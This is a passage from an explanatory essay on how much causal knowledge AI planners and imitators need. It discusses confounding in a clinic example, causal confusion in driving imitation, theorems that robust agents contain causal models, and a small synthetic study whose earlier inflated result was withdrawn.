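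Neither error goes away with a larger model or more of the same data, because the model already predicts the original players correctly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions removes both errors. In the card game, the odds of starting with a diamond double at each retraining, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. They experimented with small models and simple games, but point out that training a language model to be an assistant usually includes a step of this kind.

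In the clinic example, the same method starts by treating 42% of patients, because the model imitates successful cases and 250 of the 600 patients who recovered had been treated. The model has no information about severity, so its choices are unrelated to severity and its own records show the true recovery rates of 65% with treatment and 55% without. Each retraining therefore multiplies the odds of treatment by 65/55. The share treated rises to 46%, 50% and 54%, and eventually approaches 100%. The method works here because the model continues to treat some patients and not others, unlike the planner that always withheld treatment.

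### Causal confusion in imitation

An agent can act without forecasting outcomes by copying an expert's actions, but this approach has a similar weakness. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the network can reach a low training error by braking only when the light is on, even though braking is what turns on the light. In the terms of *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the hazard on the road is a hidden confounder of the brake and the light.

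Held-out recordings don't reveal the problem. Suppose the driver brakes for 10 consecutive frames out of 100, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the first braking frame and the first frame after braking ends, so its accuracy is 98%. On the road it never brakes, because the light never comes on.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) found this pattern in several standard tasks. In one set of driving results, giving the network the car's recent path improved its predictions of the expert's next action in held-out demonstrations but made its driving much worse.

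Researchers have since found the same problem in other places and proposed many remedies:

- *Causal Machine Learning* reports that models that learn a reward from people's preferences can latch onto the wrong features even with large numbers of comparisons.
- *GABRIL* (2025) records where the expert is looking and trains the network to rely on those parts of the image.
- *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns which features to ignore. Its encoded images have 153,600 values, so it cannot check every possible selection.
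- Training on the imitator's own behaviour has the strongest theoretical support. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sequence models trained this way can eventually match an expert who has private information, while models trained only on the expert's logs latch onto confounded features.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues still called this family of problems a standing hazard, because nobody had shown that a fix for one instance works for another. In their own instance, a small network adds corrections to the actions of a large robot model, which stays unchanged. An operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large model's.

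They prove that if the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, its task is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. The small network can cancel the large model's action by copying it with a minus sign, but it then has to produce the full movement itself. They therefore remove that input. With two hours of human corrections, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

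The proof does not fully explain why the remedy works, because it allows the small network to compute any function of its inputs. If the large model is deterministic and the instruction is fixed, the network could still work out the large model's action from the camera images and cancel it. The remedy presumably works because a small network can't do this in practice. The socket results also compare a robot with and without corrections, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the input.

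### What an agent must know to cope with change

So far, missing causal knowledge has explained why agents fail. The theorem of Richens and Everitt works in the opposite direction: coping well with enough changes requires an approximate causal model. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The theorem makes several assumptions:

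- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the parts of the environment that the reward depends on. Classifying an image is an example.
- No single decision is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent has low regret under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule such as "set it to 1" or "swap 0 and 1", and under every random mixture of these. The agent is told which change has occurred.
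- The variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely balanced exceptions, which has measure zero.

The clinic example shows why the second assumption matters. Treatment adds 10 points for both severe and mild patients, so treating everyone is best regardless of how many patients are severe, and an agent could follow that policy without knowing that severity exists.

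The proof is a recipe for extracting the model from the agent's choices. An example from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has two yes-or-no variables, A and B, and an agent that scores a point for guessing A. An observer who knows the scoring rule wants to find out whether B influences A:

1. Set B to 0. The agent guesses 0, so A is more likely to be 0 than 1. The choice doesn't show how much more likely.
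2. Find an intervention that changes the guess. Setting A to 1 does so.
3. Combine them. With probability q, set B to 0; otherwise, set A to 1. Tell the agent q, but not which of the two happened.
4. Find the q at which the agent's guess switches. Let p be the probability that A is 0 when B is set to 0. Guessing 0 is right with probability pq, and guessing 1 with probability 1 − pq, so the two tie when pq = ½. The switch comes at q = 5/7, which gives p = 0.7.
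5. Repeat with B set to 1. The agent now guesses 1, so the second intervention sets A to 0. The switch comes at q = 5/9, which means that A is 1 with probability 0.9.

A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0 but only 0.1 when B is 1, so B influences A. In a larger system, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the reward and works backwards through their causes.

An imperfect agent's choices determine p only approximately. If its regret can be as high as 0.05 points per guess, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, which puts p between 0.67 and 0.74. The recovered graph would omit any influence too weak to detect with this precision. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

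### Agents that change their environment

Most planners do affect the things their reward depends on. A sprinkler system, for example, is rewarded for making the grass wet. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to such tasks. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

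The extension requires the observer to know more in advance. In the workshop version, which contains the example with A and B, the observer must already know how the decision connects to the variables around it, and the probabilities for everything the decision directly affects. At the clinic, treatment directly affects recovery, so the method would take the effect of treatment as given, although the planner got that effect wrong. The method could recover more distant parts of the system, such as what causes severity.

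### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent fully observes the environment's state, and that every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch", or a choice between sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

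They prove that the agent's choices determine the probability P of each transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses either-or goals, such as opening a door at most 60 times in 100 attempts or opening it more than 60 times. The agent must commit to one, and a competent agent's choice shows roughly whether the door opens on more than 60% of attempts.

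For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 101 steps, the bound is 7 percentage points when P is 50%. When P is 1%, the bound is 1.5 points, which is more than P, so the agent need not know much about rare events. If the agent considers only the immediate result of its next action, its choices may provide no information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that behaves optimally for such goals whatever those probabilities are.

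They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

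Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a machine's pressure and warning lamp always change together, within one time step. A planner that knows how each of the machine's buttons affects both can bring about any state the machine can reach, without knowing whether the lamp responds to the pressure or the pressure to the lamp. If somebody disconnects the lamp, the planner does need to know this.

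### Why familiar success proves so little

These theorems assume competence across a vast range of interventions or goals, so summarizing them as "capable agents have causal models" is inaccurate. Good results in familiar conditions cover only a tiny part of that range. The network that copied the brake light was 98% accurate on recorded driving, but a single change, letting it drive, exposed its reliance on the light.

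Training for high performance also doesn't guarantee a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that a learner can't become robust in their sense if its training data don't identify the causal relations. The clinic's records don't identify them, and the mechanisms that fit the records require opposite policies.

An agent may also be competent under some changes and not others, and its choices may then reveal part of a causal model. Finding out which part requires testing the agent under those changes. Under the theorems, evidence that an agent is robust can also be evidence that it has causal knowledge, but the evidence of robustness has to come from such tests.

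### Does an explicit graph help a planner?

Even if a robust agent must contain a causal model, it doesn't follow that engineers should build one in. Madapathi's *Outcome-Aware Agents* tested whether they should in October 2026. Madapathi works for a company, ThinkingDBx. The study is small and entirely synthetic, with five random causal graphs of 10 variables and two of 20.

The planner receives six possible actions, each setting a variable to some value. It simulates each action for three steps, discards those predicted to push a safety variable past its limit, and picks the most promising of the rest. If none remains, it does nothing. The structured model has a separate small network for each variable, learns which variables feed into which, and represents an action by replacing the target variable's mechanism. The three baselines, including a small transformer and a model in the style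 of the planner Dreamer, lack this structure.

Half of the training steps set a random variable to a random value, so the data contained interventions and the baselines could learn the effects of actions without any causal machinery. Madapathi also tested each baseline with a correction that handled the chosen action exactly, so that the remaining differences came from how well each model predicted what happened next.

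The table shows excess safety violations on a scale where 0 is a planner that knows the true equations and 1 is a planner that assumes actions do nothing:

| Planner's model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best baseline, with correction | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
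| Structured, using learned latent factors | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Structured, given the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the structured model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The result for two variables is more convincing, with the structured model safer in 13 of 15 pairs. No model had been trained on data with two variables set at once, and separate mechanisms should help in this case because a planner can combine mechanisms learned from different interventions. The results for 20 variables also favor the structured model but come from only two graphs.

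The version with learned latent factors did worse than every baseline. For example, it applied an action on the third observed variable to its own third latent factor, though nothing in its training made the two correspond. Handling the chosen action exactly, as in the corrected baselines, halved its excess violations on the 10-variable graphs, from 0.68 to 0.34. Latent variables are hard to identify, and in practice a causal operation on the wrong variable can be worse than none.

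A sparse graph was not always necessary. On the 10-variable graphs with one variable set, the best score of any model, 0.20, came from a latent model that kept all its connections and also trained on pairs showing what a different action would have done. Even the planner with the true graph fell well short of the ideal, so much of the remaining error came from imprecise mechanisms and noisy starting observations.

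### A 36-fold gain that disappeared

An earlier version of the study reported that the structured model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a transformer, 0.5% compared with 18.0%. Madapathi withdrew this claim after rerunning the experiments and finding two faults.

The first was that the structured model had learned an empty graph, one with no arrows, in every run. The earlier version had reported a distance of 8 between the learned graph and the true one, and presented this as a precise recovery. The true graph had eight arrows, so an empty graph would also have a distance of 8.

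The second fault was in the task. Every action set the safety or goal variable directly, so a model needed to know only that setting a variable to 2 makes it about 2. The unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5, but the training values stopped at 1.5, so the comparison measured how well models extrapolate to larger numbers. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

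Scoring an empty graph and running a planner that ignores the current state are easy checks that would have exposed these faults. The new study includes better controls, but it still gives the structured model an advantage because the simulated worlds have the same form as the model's equations. Madapathi also didn't tune the baselines for the new tasks.

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), the benefit of a causal graph also depended on the conditions. Models with and without the graph predicted equally well when they had matching data and full observations, but the graph helped when they had only partial observations or when the environment's layout changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how a planner could use a causal model without knowing what has changed, by tracking the probability of each possible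 change as well as each possible state.

### Planners that succeed without a graph

Dreamer learns a compressed internal state from images, predicts how that state would change under different actions, and uses these predictions to improve its behaviour. Kori and Russo note that it works across diverse tasks even though its internal states need not have any causal meaning. MuZero, as Kim describes it, goes further by keeping only the information that matters for predicting reward and choosing actions. It does not need to reconstruct what the environment looks like.

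These systems succeed partly because they meet the conditions for reading actions as interventions. They learn mainly from actions they chose themselves, so an expert's hidden knowledge doesn't confound the data. They also try many actions and keep training on the results, which corrects the errors that Douglas and colleagues describe. They can therefore correctly predict the effects of their actions in situations they have explored, even without a causal graph. But a system with the same design would withhold treatment if it were trained on the clinic's two columns.

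### The least a planner has to know

For a single decision, a planner only needs to identify the best action. At the clinic, evidence that treatment raises the chance of recovery is enough. The planner doesn't need the figures of 65% and 55%, a causal graph or an explanation of how the treatment works.

If none of the model's forecasts is wrong by more than ε, the action with the highest forecast is at most 2ε worse than the best action, because the model may underestimate the best action by ε and overestimate the chosen one by ε. Errors that affect all actions equally do not change the choice. If the clinic's planner had overestimated recovery by 15 points both with and without treatment, it would still have treated everyone. It failed because the records made treatment look 15 points worse than it was and no treatment look 15 points better.

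More ambitious planners need to know more:

| What the planner has to do | What it needs to know | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Make one choice in a known situation | Which action gives the best result there | The size of the effect |
| Pursue one goal over many steps | How actions change whatever affects later rewards | Everything else about the environment |
| Pursue many goals over many steps | Roughly how likely each action is to lead to each next state | The direction of influence between things that change together |
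| Cope with any change to the environment | Approximately what causes what, and how strongly | Influences too weak to affect the result much |

Sometimes the available evidence doesn't show which action is best. The clinic's two-column records are compatible with treatment adding 10 points, subtracting 20 or doing nothing. Treating everyone could therefore do 20 points worse than the best policy, and treating no one could do 10 points worse. Treating a randomly chosen third of patients limits the loss to about 7 points whichever mechanism is correct. It also provides a randomised trial, from which the planner can soon learn whether treatment helps.
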